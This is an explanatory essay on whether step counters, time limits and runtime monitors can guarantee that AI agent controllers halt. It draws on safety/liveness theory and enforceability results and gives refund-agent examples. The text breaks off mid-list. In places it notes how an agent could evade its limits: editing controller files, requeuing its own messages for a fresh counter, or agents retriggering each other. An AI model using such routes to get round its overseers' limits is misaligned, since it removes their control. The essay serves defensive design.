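# Deterministic stopping as a safety property for autonomous AI agents: what can and cannot be guaranteed

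## What an agent is and who can stop it

An AI agent is a language model that an ordinary computer program runs in a loop, so that the model's text can lead to actions such as a payment or an email. The model is a trained network that only turns input text into output text. The program calls the model, carries out the actions and decides whether to continue. Many authors call this program the harness, but "controller" describes its role more plainly.

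Because the controller is ordinary code, its builder can make it stop after a fixed number of rounds and prove that it will, whatever the model writes. This proof is called a termination guarantee. Few other facts about agents can be proved, so the guarantee is attractive but also easy to oversell. People call it a safety property, which in the technical sense means that any violation would show up within a finite part of a run, not that the agent does no harm.

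### The loop

A language model "on its own only writes text" (Joshi, 2026, *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*), so someone has to write a program that turns the text into actions. The model requests an action by writing a tool call, a short structured passage that names an available function and supplies its arguments. This program, the controller, reads the call, runs the function and adds the result to the text for the next round. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, divides the work in the same way, with the model proposing next steps and the harness determining what the model sees and can do.

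Suppose an online shop sets up an agent to handle refund requests. The controller offers it three tools, which read an order, issue a refund and send an email. It also allows at most 50 steps, where a step is one call to the model and the tool calls that follow from it. The core of the controller fits in eight lines:

```
text = instructions + customer's message
repeat at most 50 times:
    reply = model(text)
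    if reply contains no tool call:
        return "finished", reply
    results = run every tool call in reply
    text = text + reply + results
return "step limit reached"
```

A customer writes that a £40 kettle arrived cracked. In the first step, the model replies with a call to read the order, and the controller fetches the record and appends it to the model's input. In the second step, the input includes the price and delivery date, and the model replies with a call to refund £40, which the controller passes to the payment service. In the third step, the model calls the email tool, and the controller sends the customer an email. In the fourth step, the model writes a short summary with no tool call, so the controller ends the run with 46 steps unused.

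Commercial products follow the same pattern. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents a run in which Claude repairs failing software tests. Claude runs the tests and gets three failures, then reads two files, then edits one of them and reruns the tests, and finally reports success in plain text. That is four steps, counting the final text, and a limit of two would have ended the run before the edit. (Anthropic calls a step a "turn", while Joshi uses "turn" for the whole run, so readers comparing limits have to check which meaning applies.) Robots can run on the same few lines too. In *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), the only notable change is that the model makes exactly one tool call per step, because the consequences of physical actions are hard to predict.

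### Four ways a run can end

OpenAI's developer guide *Running agents* describes a controller that loops until it reaches "a real stopping point". Several things can count as a stopping point, and different parties decide them.

The kettle run ended because the model wrote a reply without a tool call. The shop's programmer had chosen that stopping condition in advance, but when it was met, and whether it was met at all, depended on the model's output. Some other controllers provide a special tool for declaring the task complete, and the AutoGen framework matches a string in the model's output, according to *$\lambda_A$* (2026), a formal study that examined 663 agent configurations from GitHub. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) prompts the model again if it declares the task complete while items on its task list remain open. None of these methods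 sets an upper limit on the run. According to Anthropic's documentation, a loop without limits continues until Claude finishes on its own, which can take a long time on a request like "improve this codebase". Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *When Agents Do Not Stop* that an exit controlled by model output "is not a deterministic bound".

Now suppose the customer's order number matches nothing, and the model keeps calling the order tool with new guesses. After 50 steps, the controller doesn't start another. Whoever set that limit before the run began made the decision to stop, and the controller only counts steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 20 to 50 steps as the typical range, and Joshi's own controller allows about 100. Builders also limit spending, time, retries and the amount of text. Anthropic's software checks spending against the limit only after a reply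 has arrived, because the price depends on the reply's length. Spending can therefore exceed the limit by the cost of that reply, plus whatever any helper agents spend before they stop. If a message is waiting in the queue when the previous one reaches its step limit, the step count restarts for the waiting message, but the spending total carries over.

Shrivastava (2026) points out in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* that a fixed limit doesn't depend on content, so it wastes rounds on easy tasks and cuts hard ones short. The shop's limit of 50 is a guess about how long refunds take.

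A person or a monitoring program can act on more information than that. A clerk watching the log may notice a refund going to the wrong customer, or a monitoring program (which may itself contain a model) may flag a third refund on one order. Either can issue a stop order, an instruction to end this particular run before its limit. The decision to stop then comes from outside the loop and responds to what is happening inside it. The controller still has to carry out the order, and the programmer would have to add a way to receive it, since the eight lines above have none. If the clerk instead types "please stop" into the conversation, that changes only the model's input, and whether the run stops depends on the model's next reply.

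Finally, the program can fail because the connection drops, the payment service rejects the shop's credentials, or the controller itself crashes. Nobody chooses when this happens, but a programmer can decide in advance which errors the controller should retry and which should end the run. Failures are easy to mistake for success. Joshi asks that every run end with exactly one recorded reason, because otherwise "a turn that finished and a turn that died look the same". When a reply broke off without a stated reason for stopping, his own controller stored the fragment as a complete answer.

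A working controller usually has several of these stopping conditions, and the first one met ends the run. Only one of the five conditions in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* counts as success, and it requires a separate check that the agent has met its goal, not just the model's claim that it has.

### The case for keeping control in code

In the refund loop, the model chooses which tools to use, in what order, and usually when to stop, while the code sets an outer limit. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-as-Code* that this division of labour is a mistake. They observe that some work, such as repeating a step eight times or running a check before a write, is correct only if a machine executes it exactly as specified, which programming languages do without fail. Other work, such as summarising a complaint, has no single correct output and needs judgement, which models are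 good at. But a model's output is sampled from a probability distribution, even when that output decides what to do next or whether the task is done. A better prompt or a stronger model makes a wrong decision rarer but does not rule it out, and the chance of at least one wrong decision grows with the length of the run.

In their example, the task is to fetch eight web pages, summarise each and write a report. A model that controls the sequence may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early, whereas a three-line loop visits all eight. They propose that the program control the sequence and call the model only where it needs judgement. The shop's program would read the order, call the model to judge whether the complaint qualifies, issue one refund if the answer is yes, and then send the email. The model could still misjudge the complaint, but it could not issue a second refund,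 because the program requests only one.

If each control decision is right 99 per cent of the time and errors are independent, the probability that a run of 50 decisions contains no errors is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. This calculation treats every error as final, but an agent that reads the wrong order can often correct itself one step later, so errors probably compound less in practice than Qi and colleagues suggest.

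Their evidence gives their claim limited support. On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a real desktop computer, they report that their agent succeeded on 86.8 per cent of tasks within 15 steps. The strongest rival reached 80.4 per cent with up to 100 steps, and the same underlying model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 72.1 per cent in its ordinary set-up. These are the developers' own figures, for three of the benchmark's domains. The rivals' scores come from a public leaderboard, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of control flow.

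Qi and colleagues also concede that exploratory work with no known structure may go better with the model in charge. Refunds have a known structure, and for them the proposal seems sensible to both sceptics and enthusiasts.

A termination guarantee requires much less than the whole proposal. The model can choose every action inside the loop as long as the code controls the step counter and every path back to the model passes through it. The guarantee fails in one of Joshi's corner cases, where a route continues the run but skips the counter, so the run never reaches its limit.

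### Three meanings of "deterministic"

Writers on agents use "deterministic" in three senses. A decision is deterministic if a fixed rule makes it, as when the controller compares a counter with 50. A system is deterministic if it does the same thing every time it gets the same input. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) uses the word this way, to mean that we expect the same response to the same prompt. A result is deterministic if it holds for every possible run, not just most of them. Shrivastava uses all three senses in one paper. He divides his test questions by a fixed rule, remarks that a model's output is not deterministic from one call to the next, and proves "deterministic termination" for any sequence of drafts the model might produce.

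Language models do not reliably repeat their output when given the same input. Part of the variation is deliberate, since a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. Outputs can still vary when temperature is set to zero. *GYROval* (2026) cites a test in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. The completions differed because of how the server groups requests into batches. With software that made the calculation independent of the grouping, all 1,000 were identical. Repeatable output is therefore achievable, but customers of a commercial service cannot count on it.

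This variation also affects what agents do. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks and ran each task ten times per model, for a total of 1,140 runs. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so any differences came from the model. The agents mostly used the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical sequences. The arguments they passed to those tools were less similar, at 0.69, and the final texts matched word for word less than 5 per cent of the time. The exact figures may not hold for newer models or other temperatures, because the study used older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, at a temperature of 1.0. Yagubyan found that the differences in arguments did little harm because they were mostly different phrasings of the same thing. I would not expect them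 to be as harmless for a refund tool, where one of the arguments is a sum of money.

Yagubyan's controller allowed at most ten iterations in every run, however much the runs differed. A termination guarantee needs a fixed rule and a result that holds for every run. It does not require the runs to be identical, so the model can be random to any degree.

A fixed rule alone does not guarantee that an agent will stop, as Shrivastava's method illustrates. His controller has one model draft an answer and another criticise it, and ends the process when successive drafts barely differ in meaning for two rounds running. On 60 test questions, this used 38 per cent fewer tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge) than always running six rounds, with no detectable loss of quality. The rule always produces the same result from the same drafts, but it would never be triggered if the drafts kept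 changing, so he also keeps an unconditional cap.

A very high probability of stopping is not enough either. Suppose the shop replaced its counter with a rule that gives the run a one-in-ten chance of ending after each step. Runs would last ten steps on average, and the probability of a run never ending would be zero. But about one run in 200 would last more than 50 steps (0.9⁵⁰ is roughly 0.005), and no maximum length could be guaranteed.

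### Two claims to keep apart

*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) builds on a similar division between a varying model and a fixed rule. The model's work can vary freely inside a bounded region, but its result must meet conditions fixed in advance before anything downstream may rely on it. Applying this rule requires checking the model's output through tests, policy checks or a person's approval, whereas the shop's step limit depends only on a counter.

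That difference separates the claim that the refund agent's controller halts from the claim that the model's outputs are well-behaved. The controller halts if it starts at most 50 steps and then ends the run, whatever the model replies. This is a claim about a short program, and it covers every possible reply, even absurd ones. Whether the refund goes to the right customer in the right amount, and whether the email describes it truthfully, depends on which replies the model actually gives. A phrase like "guaranteed to stop safely" conflates the two claims.

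## Why termination is a liveness property and a limit is a safety property

The claim that the refund agent's controller halts has two parts: the controller begins at most 50 steps, and it then ends the run. A program can meet the first and fail the second, and computer scientists prove them by different methods.

In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) wanted to prove claims about programs that run several processes at once, because the processes can interleave in too many ways to test. He called a claim that "something will not happen" a safety property, and a claim that "something must happen" a liveness property. In his safety example, two processes share a small store of messages, and the sender must never put a message into a full store. His liveness example was that a program terminates if its input is correct.

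### Runs as logs, properties as sets

Lamport's wording was informal. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, turned it into mathematics. Their definitions are easiest to follow if we picture a run as a log with one entry per event: step 1 begins, the model replies, a tool returns a result, step 2 begins. To make every log infinite, they repeat the last entry of a finished run for ever, so a refund run that ends after four steps becomes four steps of events followed by "halted, halted, halted" without end. (They record a program's states where this picture records events, but the definitions come out the same.)

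A property is then a set of logs. A program has the property if every log it can produce belongs to the set. Write P for the property, σ for an infinite log, σᵢ for its first i entries, α for any finite log and β for any infinite continuation:

```
P is a safety property if:
    for every σ not in P there is an i such that
    σᵢ followed by β is outside P, for every β

P is a liveness property if:
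    for every α there is some β such that
    α followed by β is in P
```

A log that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable entry, and no later entry can undo the violation. With a liveness property, any finite log can still be continued in a way that satisfies the property.

"No 51st step begins" is a safety property because any log that violates it contains the entry "step 51 begins", and no later entry can remove it. "The agent eventually halts" is a liveness property because, whatever a finite log contains, the next entry could be "halted". Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier state in *On the Expressiveness of some Runtime Validation Techniques* that a counterexample to a safety property is finite, while a counterexample to a liveness property is always infinite. A 51st step in the log therefore proves that the limit failed. Logging 10,000 steps without a halt is good reason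 to worry, but it doesn't prove that the agent will never halt, since it might do so at step 10,001.

Safety and liveness properties also need different proofs. For a safety property, Alpern and Schneider point to an invariance argument, which shows that a condition (here, that the counter is at most 50) holds at the start and that no event can break it. Proving a liveness property requires a quantity that keeps decreasing and cannot decrease forever. The number of steps left would work, provided that it does keep decreasing.

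### Splitting the claim in two

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let S be the smallest safety property that contains it, and let L contain every log except those that are in S but not in P. The logs in both S and L are then exactly the logs in P.

The last step is to show that L is a liveness property. If it were not, some finite log α would have all its continuations outside L, and so inside S but outside P. Removing those continuations from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contains P, which is impossible because S is the smallest such property.

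For the refund agent, take P to be "the controller halts after beginning at most 50 steps". Any finite log with 50 steps or fewer could still end in a halt, so S, the smallest safety property containing P, is "no 51st step begins". The logs that satisfy S but not P are those that never reach a 51st step and never halt. L excludes exactly those logs, so it amounts to "either the run halts or a 51st step begins". A step counter enforces S but not L, because a run can get stuck before the 51st step without halting.

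Alpern and Schneider show that any property of a program with more than one state is also the intersection of two liveness properties. The split into S and L is more useful here because a few lines of code can guarantee S.

### A run that hangs in step 7

Suppose the controller sends a request to the payment service in step 7, and the service accepts the connection but never responds. The controller keeps waiting and never starts step 8. The run therefore stays within the 50-step limit but never ends.

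Lamport's safety proofs hold even if the computer runs one process forever and ignores the others, but he had to rule out such executions before he could prove liveness. The corresponding assumption for an agent is that every model call and tool call eventually returns or fails, so every step ends. Under that assumption, the controller halts because it begins at most 50 steps.

Shrivastava needs the same assumption to prove that his drafting loop halts even if an adversary chooses the drafts. In the proof, the critic raises the round counter by one each round, and an unconditional clause ends the loop once the counter reaches its maximum. If a call to the critic never returned, the counter would never reach that maximum and the loop would not halt.

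A builder who does not want to assume that steps end can set a time limit instead. Suppose the log also records a "tick" every second. "The run halts before tick 600" is a safety property, because anyone reading the log at tick 600 can see whether it has failed. The deadline turns a liveness claim into a safety claim. But a controller that checks the clock only between steps would never check it again after step 7 hung. The clock must be able to interrupt a pending call, for instance through a time limit on each call.

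### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) examines which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and terminating the program when the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. A 50-step limit does too, since the controller watches for the start of each step and blocks the 51st.

Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. His argument rests on how little a monitor can observe:

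- A monitor observes one run, so it can enforce only rules that a single log settles. A ban on leaking a secret is not such a rule, because whether an output reveals the secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different.
- A monitor cannot observe the future. If a log breaks the rule so far, the monitor cannot let it pass in the hope that later events will put things right, because the program might stop at that very point.
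- A monitor that rejects a run has to do so after finitely many events.

A rule that meets all of these conditions is a safety property. The conditions leave out any guarantee that an action will happen, as one of Schneider's examples shows. Once a customer has paid, a monitor can block every action by the seller except delivering the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver. A seller who stops acting has broken no rule that the monitor can enforce.

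A monitor cannot enforce "the agent eventually halts" either. A monitor that enforced only this rule would never have grounds to stop a run, because the run might be about to halt by itself. The 50-step limit enforces a stricter rule, that no run may begin a 51st step. If every step ends, any run that follows this rule also halts. The limit also cuts off runs that would have finished properly at step 60.

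This explains much of the appeal of limits. The controller needs to store only one number and can enforce the limit without any prediction about the model. Limits also combine well. Monitors that run side by side enforce all their rules, so a team can add a spending limit without reconsidering the step limit. The recursion limits and iteration caps that Hou and colleagues found in mainstream agent frameworks are rules of this type.

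Schneider makes three assumptions about his monitors. The rule must not need more memory than a real computer has, and a step counter meets this condition. The monitor must have enough control over the program to stop it. The program must not be able to tamper with the monitor, for example by overwriting its variables, but an agent with a tool that can edit the controller's files could do so.

The need for control also explains why some safety properties are impossible to enforce. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because a breach would occur at a definite moment, but the passage of time causes the breach, and no monitor can stop time. If the rule counts execution steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it by stopping the program.

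*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates events that a monitor can prevent from events that it can only observe, such as clock ticks. A monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure", because it can refuse logins until enough ticks have passed. It cannot enforce "every request gets a delivery within three time units", because the rule is broken by a tick, which the monitor cannot prevent. By the same reasoning, a controller can guarantee that no step begins after minute ten. It can guarantee that the run is over by minute ten only if its timer can interrupt a running step on its own and the interruption works in time.

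### The agent that never starts

An agent can satisfy a limit by doing nothing. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) assumes that the empty run satisfies every property, because a program that has not started cannot have violated anything. A refund agent that never starts therefore respects every step limit, spending limit and deadline the shop could set.

Ligatti and his co-authors use two requirements to rule out useless monitors. A monitor is sound if everything it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent if it does not change the meaning of runs that already obey the rule. A monitor that blocks everything is sound for any rule, but the transparency requirement excludes it in all but the most trivial cases. Transparency does not protect against a bad rule, however. If the shop sets the limit at zero steps, a monitor that blocks every step is both sound and transparent.

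They also studied more powerful monitors, which they call edit automata. An edit automaton can suppress a program's actions or insert its own, as well as cut the run off. It can therefore hold back a series of actions, let the program continue as if they had taken place, and release them only once the series proves acceptable. Databases use much the same technique to ensure that a transaction happens completely or not at all.

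Ligatti, Bauer and Walker later proved in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) that edit automata can enforce more than safety properties. Leaving aside some technical conditions and a corner case, they can enforce a class called renewal properties, for which an infinite run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are valid. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties, such as "a run that does anything must eventually perform an audit". To enforce this, the monitor withholds the run's actions until the audit comes, and if the audit never comes, no action takes effect.

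Termination is not a renewal property. Each finite beginning of an endless run, taken as a complete run, terminates, so an endless run has infinitely many valid beginnings but is itself invalid. Even an edit automaton therefore cannot enforce plain termination while leaving every terminating run unchanged. Like a simpler monitor, it needs a stricter rule, such as a step limit.

Holding back an agent's actions is difficult because the model often needs a real result from one tool call before it can choose the next step. Ligatti and colleagues observe that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the program to react to the reply, and then decide not to send it, because no reply will come unless the email is really sent.

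### Halting on every run and halting with probability 1

If every step ends, a step limit makes the controller halt on every run. Researchers who study programs with random choices often accept a weaker guarantee, almost-sure termination. *Positive Almost-Sure Termination* (2023) defines this as halting with probability 1. *A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination* (McIver, Morgan and colleagues, 2017) states the same condition as a total probability of zero for never-ending runs. For example, a program that tosses a fair coin until it lands heads could toss tails forever, but the probability of that is zero.

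An agent needs a counter even if the model has some chance of declaring itself finished at every step. Suppose that chance is 0.05 at each step, independent of what came before. As with the one-in-ten stopping rule considered earlier, the agent halts with probability 1 but has no maximum run length. The average run is 20 steps, yet 7.7 per cent of runs go past 50 steps (0.95⁵⁰) and 0.6 per cent go past 100.

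The average running time may not be finite either. *Modular Verification for Almost-Sure Termination of Probabilistic Programs* (2019) notes that a finite expected running time implies almost-sure termination, but not the reverse. The standard counterexample is a random walk that moves up or down by one with equal probability until it reaches zero. An agent would behave this way if it started with one open task and each step either completed a task or uncovered a new one, with equal probability. It would finish all its tasks with probability 1, but the expected number of steps is infinite. About 11 per cent of such runs last more than 50 steps, and 2.5 per cent last more than 1,000.

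Nor does a chance of stopping at every step guarantee even probability 1. Suppose that the model becomes less likely to finish as the run goes on, and that its chance of stopping at step k is 1/(k+1)². That is a quarter at the first step, a ninth at the second and a sixteenth at the third. The probability that a run is still going after n steps is the product of the chances of not stopping:

```
(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × ... × (1 − 1/(n+1)²)  =  (n + 2) / (2(n + 1))
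```

As n grows, this approaches one half, so half of all runs never stop, even though the model could have stopped at any step. The danger is also hard to spot from the logs. After 50 steps, 49 per cent of runs have ended, and only about another one per cent ever will.

Nobody knows which of these curves a given agent follows, and the independence assumed in the first example is doubtful. A model's next reply depends on the text so far, so a model that has read 40 of its own failed attempts may well be less likely to stop than a fresh one. Outsiders also influence that text. Under the definition in *Positive Almost-Sure Termination*, a program must halt with probability 1 for every "scheduler", meaning no matter how an adversary makes the choices that are not left to chance. For an agent, those choices include the customer's messages and the results that the tools return. If someone could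 show that the model's chance of stopping at each step never fell below 0.05, whatever it read, the average run would last at most 20 steps against any adversary. Showing this for a language model seems very hard, because it can receive practically any text.

The step counter doesn't need such an estimate. Shrivastava can prove that his loop halts, but he only conjectures that successive drafts move closer together on average. He supports the conjecture with measurements and statistical tests, and says he makes no guarantee.

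### Two senses of "safety"

A claim is a safety property because of its form, whatever its subject. Alpern and Schneider require only that the "bad thing", if it happens, happens at an identifiable point, and they concede that "good things" and "bad things" are not well-defined concepts. "The agent never sends an apology" is therefore a safety property, and so is "the agent never refunds more than the customer paid".

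The technical sense of "safety" is somewhat related to the everyday one. Schneider remarks that safety-critical systems are mostly concerned with enforcing safety properties, and many harms are events that must not occur. But someone has to write a rule that forbids the particular harm, and "no 51st step begins" only limits the number of steps. An agent can obey that rule and still refund the wrong customer in step 2.

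Some harms come from something not happening, such as a customer never receiving a refund they are owed. "Every customer who is owed a refund eventually gets it" is a liveness property, not a safety property, so a monitor that can only stop runs cannot enforce it.

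## How a controller is proved to halt, and where real programs lack a limit

Computer scientists call the decreasing quantity in a termination proof a variant or a ranking function. The simplest kind is a whole number that falls on every pass through a loop and cannot go below zero. For the refund agent's controller, it is the number of steps left.

### A number that can only fall

Alan Turing used this method in a three-page paper of June 1949, *Checking a large routine*, as Wiedijk recounts in *A large routine*. Turing's example computes the factorial of n (1 × 2 × ... × n) by repeated addition. A counter r starts at 1 and rises by one on each pass through the main loop, which repeats while r is less than n. The falling number is n − r. For n = 5, it falls by one each pass from 4 to 0, and the loop then ends. Filliâtre's *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)* writes the routine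 for Why3, a tool for proving facts about programs, and names n − r as the variant. Such a proof covers every n, which testing cannot do.

Floyd's *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967) set a general standard for proofs about programs, including proofs that they terminate. In *How can we reason about software?* (2021), Leroy counts Turing's and Floyd's papers among the three that started the field. In Floyd's version, the quantity that falls as the program runs doesn't have to be a whole number. It can take values from any ordered set in which no sequence falls forever. Fractions don't qualify, because the sequence 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on never stops falling.

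In the refund controller, the line "repeat at most 50 times" hides the counter. With the counter written out, the loop looks like this:

```
left = 50
while left > 0:
    left = left - 1
    reply = model(text)
    if reply contains no tool call:
        return "finished", reply
    results = run every tool call in reply
    text = text + reply + results
return "step limit reached"
```

The variable `left` starts at 50. Each pass subtracts one from it, and no other line changes it. The loop condition prevents a 51st pass because `left` would be zero. The controller therefore halts if every step ends, even when an attacker has shaped the replies.

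Each step contains a smaller loop, because one reply can request several tool calls. The variant of that loop is the number of calls left to run, which is finite because a reply has finite length. The pair (steps left, calls left) can be ordered like words in a dictionary, by the first number and then the second. Running a tool lowers the second number. Starting a new step lowers the first and may raise the second by any finite amount, so a run might pass through (49, 2), (49, 1), (49, 0) and then (48, 20). The pair decreases each time and cannot do so forever, so the controller halts. Floyd used an ordering of this kind in a proof about division, although Filliâtre, in *Program proofs from Floyd's Assigning Meanings to Programs (1967)*, finds it more complicated than that example needs.

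But the pair doesn't limit the number of tool calls. If a reply may contain 20 refund calls, 50 steps allow 1,000 refunds, so a shop that wants to limit refunds has to count them separately.

### A theorem about adversarial drafts

Shrivastava first tried to base his guarantee on the drafts themselves. An earlier version of his project claimed that each round of revision is a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the distance between any two drafts by at most a fixed factor c below one. After t further rounds, the distance between successive drafts would then be at most cᵗ times the first distance, and it would drop below any threshold after a calculable number of rounds. He withdrew the claim because nobody has proved that such a factor exists for a language model. In his own measurements, the distance fell at every round in only about 5 per cent of runs.

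Shrivastava replaced the claim with a theorem that a round counter limits a run to at most T_max rounds, whatever the input, settings and drafts. The proof relies on the round number t rising by exactly one per round and on the stopping function always returning "halt" once t has reached T_max. He calls this rule unconditional because it is the only one of the four stopping rules that a user's settings can't switch off.

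His paper also prints a simplified version of the decision function. In words, it runs through these checks in order:

```
no distance recorded yet (round 1)?     continue
critic approved the draft?              halt
last k distances all small?             halt
quality no longer rising?               halt
t has reached T_max?                    halt
otherwise                               continue
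```

The "unconditional" rule comes fifth in the function, and the first line can return before the function reaches it. In round 1 there is no earlier draft to measure a distance from, so the function returns "continue" whatever the limit is. If T_max is 1, this contradicts the second fact in the proof.

With a limit of 2 or more, the contradiction disappears. From the second round on, there is always a recorded distance, since even an empty draft has a distance of 1 by definition, and the function reaches the fifth check.

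The theorem also holds for a limit of 1, but for a different reason than the proof gives. The paper's full algorithm puts the decision function inside an outer loop that runs "for t = 1 to T_max". That loop stops after T_max rounds even if the function returns "continue" every time. It also counts the rounds, a job the proof assigns to the critic. If a programmer relied on the proof alone and wrote a loop that only the decision function could end, a limit of 1 would allow two rounds.

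The slip did no harm in Shrivastava's experiments, which used a maximum of six rounds, and his real code may order the checks differently from the simplified listing. But programs often fail to enforce a limit because an early return sits above the limit check. If the first condition could stay true forever, the function would never reach the limit check on the fifth line. Moving that check to the top fixes this.

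He calls the theorem "machine-checked", meaning that a reader can rerun a set of automated tests. Tests check only particular cases, whereas a proof tool such as Why3 would have required an argument for every value of T_max, including T_max = 1, which is easy to forget to test.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proofs for the refund controller and the drafting loop hold only if every call returns, every path back to the model advances the counter, and the model cannot change the counter.

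A builder can break the second assumption with one misplaced line. Suppose the shop's programmer counts steps at the end of the loop instead of the beginning, and later adds a few lines to deal with empty replies:

```
steps = 0
while steps < 50:
    reply = model(text)
    if reply is empty:
        text = text + "Please answer."
        continue
    results = run every tool call in reply
    text = text + reply + results
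    steps = steps + 1
```

The word `continue` sends the program back to the top of the loop, skipping the line that updates `steps`. (This sketch leaves out the normal exit.) If the model keeps returning empty replies, `steps` never changes and the loop never ends, even though the second line sets a limit of 50.

Joshi's corner cases include a fault of this type, a route that skips the counter. His own controller shows how hard such routes are to find by testing. Its main loop function has 62 exits, 21 of them `continue` statements, and 65 scripted scenarios reached only 16 of the exits. He reached 61 with a separate set of tests in which a fake model provider simulated failures, such as going silent or breaking off mid-reply. Code that handles failures rarely runs in ordinary use, so a missing count there can go unnoticed for a long time.

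The third assumption usually holds, because the counter sits in the controller's memory and the model only produces text. It can fail if the agent can edit the controller's files, as the conditions on Schneider's monitors implied. An agent can also get a new counter without changing the old one, for instance if it has a tool that sends messages to its own queue and the controller starts a new count for each message. Two agents can do the same for each other. Joshi lists agents that trigger each other in a loop as a separate case and suggests a maximum length for such chains.

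The first assumption, that every call returns, is the hardest to justify, because tools can run almost anything.

### Tools that may never finish

Many agents have a tool that runs code the model has just written. The controller would need to know beforehand whether that code will finish, but no program can reliably determine whether another program will halt on a given input. The University of Strathclyde's course page *The Undecidability of the Halting Problem* presents a formal proof of this.

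The usual argument supposes that a checker can always correctly determine whether a program halts on a given input. Someone could then write a program D that takes another program's code, uses the checker to test whether that program halts when given its own code, and does the opposite. D loops forever if the result is "halts" and halts if the result is "loops". The checker is therefore wrong about D when D is given its own code, so no such checker can exist.

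Textbooks usually credit this theorem to Turing's 1936 work, and *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) examines whether that is accurate. The theorem doesn't conflict with the 1949 termination proof, because it rules out a single method that works for all programs, and people can still prove that a particular program halts. Such a proof is possible for the refund controller because it has a simple counter, but a script that a model has just written doesn't come with one.

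Analysis tools can still settle many cases if they may sometimes answer "unknown". *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do this too, using 2,328 C programs from a yearly competition for verification tools. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, would have placed second and third, with ten answers sampled per program and any disagreement counted as "unknown".

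The models' proofs were much worse than their verdicts. A model that judged a program non-terminating also had to describe an endless path through it, which a separate tool checked. When GPT-5 correctly judged a program non-terminating, the checker accepted its path only 41 per cent of the time. Accuracy also dropped as programs got longer. A controller could use such a verdict to flag a suspicious script, but not as the basis for a guarantee.

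A time limit avoids the question, as it did for the payment service that never responded. Suppose the shop allows 120 seconds for each call to the model and 300 seconds for all the tool calls in a step together. The longest possible run is then

```
50 × (120 s + 300 s) = 21,000 s = 5 h 50 min
```

plus the controller's own brief work between calls. This bound holds only if the time limits work.

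The maximum run time depends on what the time limit covers. If the 300 seconds apply to each tool call separately, and each reply requests three calls that run one after another, a step can last 1,020 seconds and the whole run 14 hours 10 minutes. If the number of calls per reply is also uncapped, the run time has no fixed maximum.

A program may also fail to enforce the time limit it sets. Joshi gave a command a limit of 3 seconds in his own program. The program reported a timeout after 3 seconds, but the command ran to completion and held up the agent for 45 seconds. This was a single test run, so it shows that the fault can happen but not how often. A builder who had put 3 seconds into the formula above would have underestimated the time by a factor of 15. To fix this, the program can either kill the command and everything it started, or move it to the background and keep track of it.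 Moving it to the background keeps the step short but leaves work running.

### Limits that multiply

Many agents can hand part of a task to a helper, which is a second agent with its own loop. Suppose the refund agent may start one helper in each step, to investigate a disputed delivery, say, and each helper has its own limit of 50 steps. Every agent in the system now obeys a limit of 50, but the total can be far higher. The main agent takes 50 steps and its 50 helpers take 50 each, which makes 2,550. If the helpers may start helpers of their own, the total is

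```
50 + 50² + 50³ = 50 + 2,500 + 125,000 = 127,550
```

If every step takes the maximum of 420 seconds and the agents take turns, 2,550 steps would last about 12 days and 127,550 steps about 620 days. But if the controller treats a helper as a tool and actually kills it after 300 seconds, the earlier bound of 5 hours 50 minutes still applies.

If helpers can start helpers to any depth, a separate step limit for each agent doesn't guarantee that the program halts. The first agent may wait in its first step for a helper, which waits in its first step for another helper, and so on without end. No agent gets beyond step 1, so none reaches its limit.

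A shared budget solves both problems. The main controller holds one number, 50, and every agent must subtract one from it before starting a step. The agents can then take at most 50 steps in total, however many there are and however deeply they nest. The proof is the same as for a single agent, because every step anywhere in the system lowers the same number. When helpers run at the same time, the program must check the number and subtract from it in one indivisible operation. Otherwise two helpers could both read the number as 1 and both take a step.

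When helpers share a budget, one of them can use up the steps that the others need. A builder can protect the others by giving each helper a smaller limit within the shared budget, without raising the total.

### A search for missing limits

Hou and colleagues wanted to know how often real projects lack a limit. They define an infinite agentic loop as a path through the program that can keep triggering costly actions, such as model calls, or keep adding to stored text, with no effective bound on the repetition. An effective bound covers the whole repeated path and does not depend on what the model or a tool returns.

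A limit on each run doesn't guarantee that the whole system halts. Suppose the shop adds a reviewing model that sends back every refund decision it doesn't approve. Each run of the refund agent still halts within 50 steps, but nothing limits how many new runs the reviewer can start.

Their program, IAL-Scan, looks for such paths by reading source code without running it. It works in four stages:

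1. It translates a project's Python code into a common description of loops, model calls, tool calls, stored text and limits. Agent frameworks often hide their loops. In LangGraph, for example, a developer links a tool back to the model through a function call, and the word "while" appears nowhere.
2. It draws these elements as a graph and finds every group in which execution can get from each element to all the others. Each group is a possible loop.
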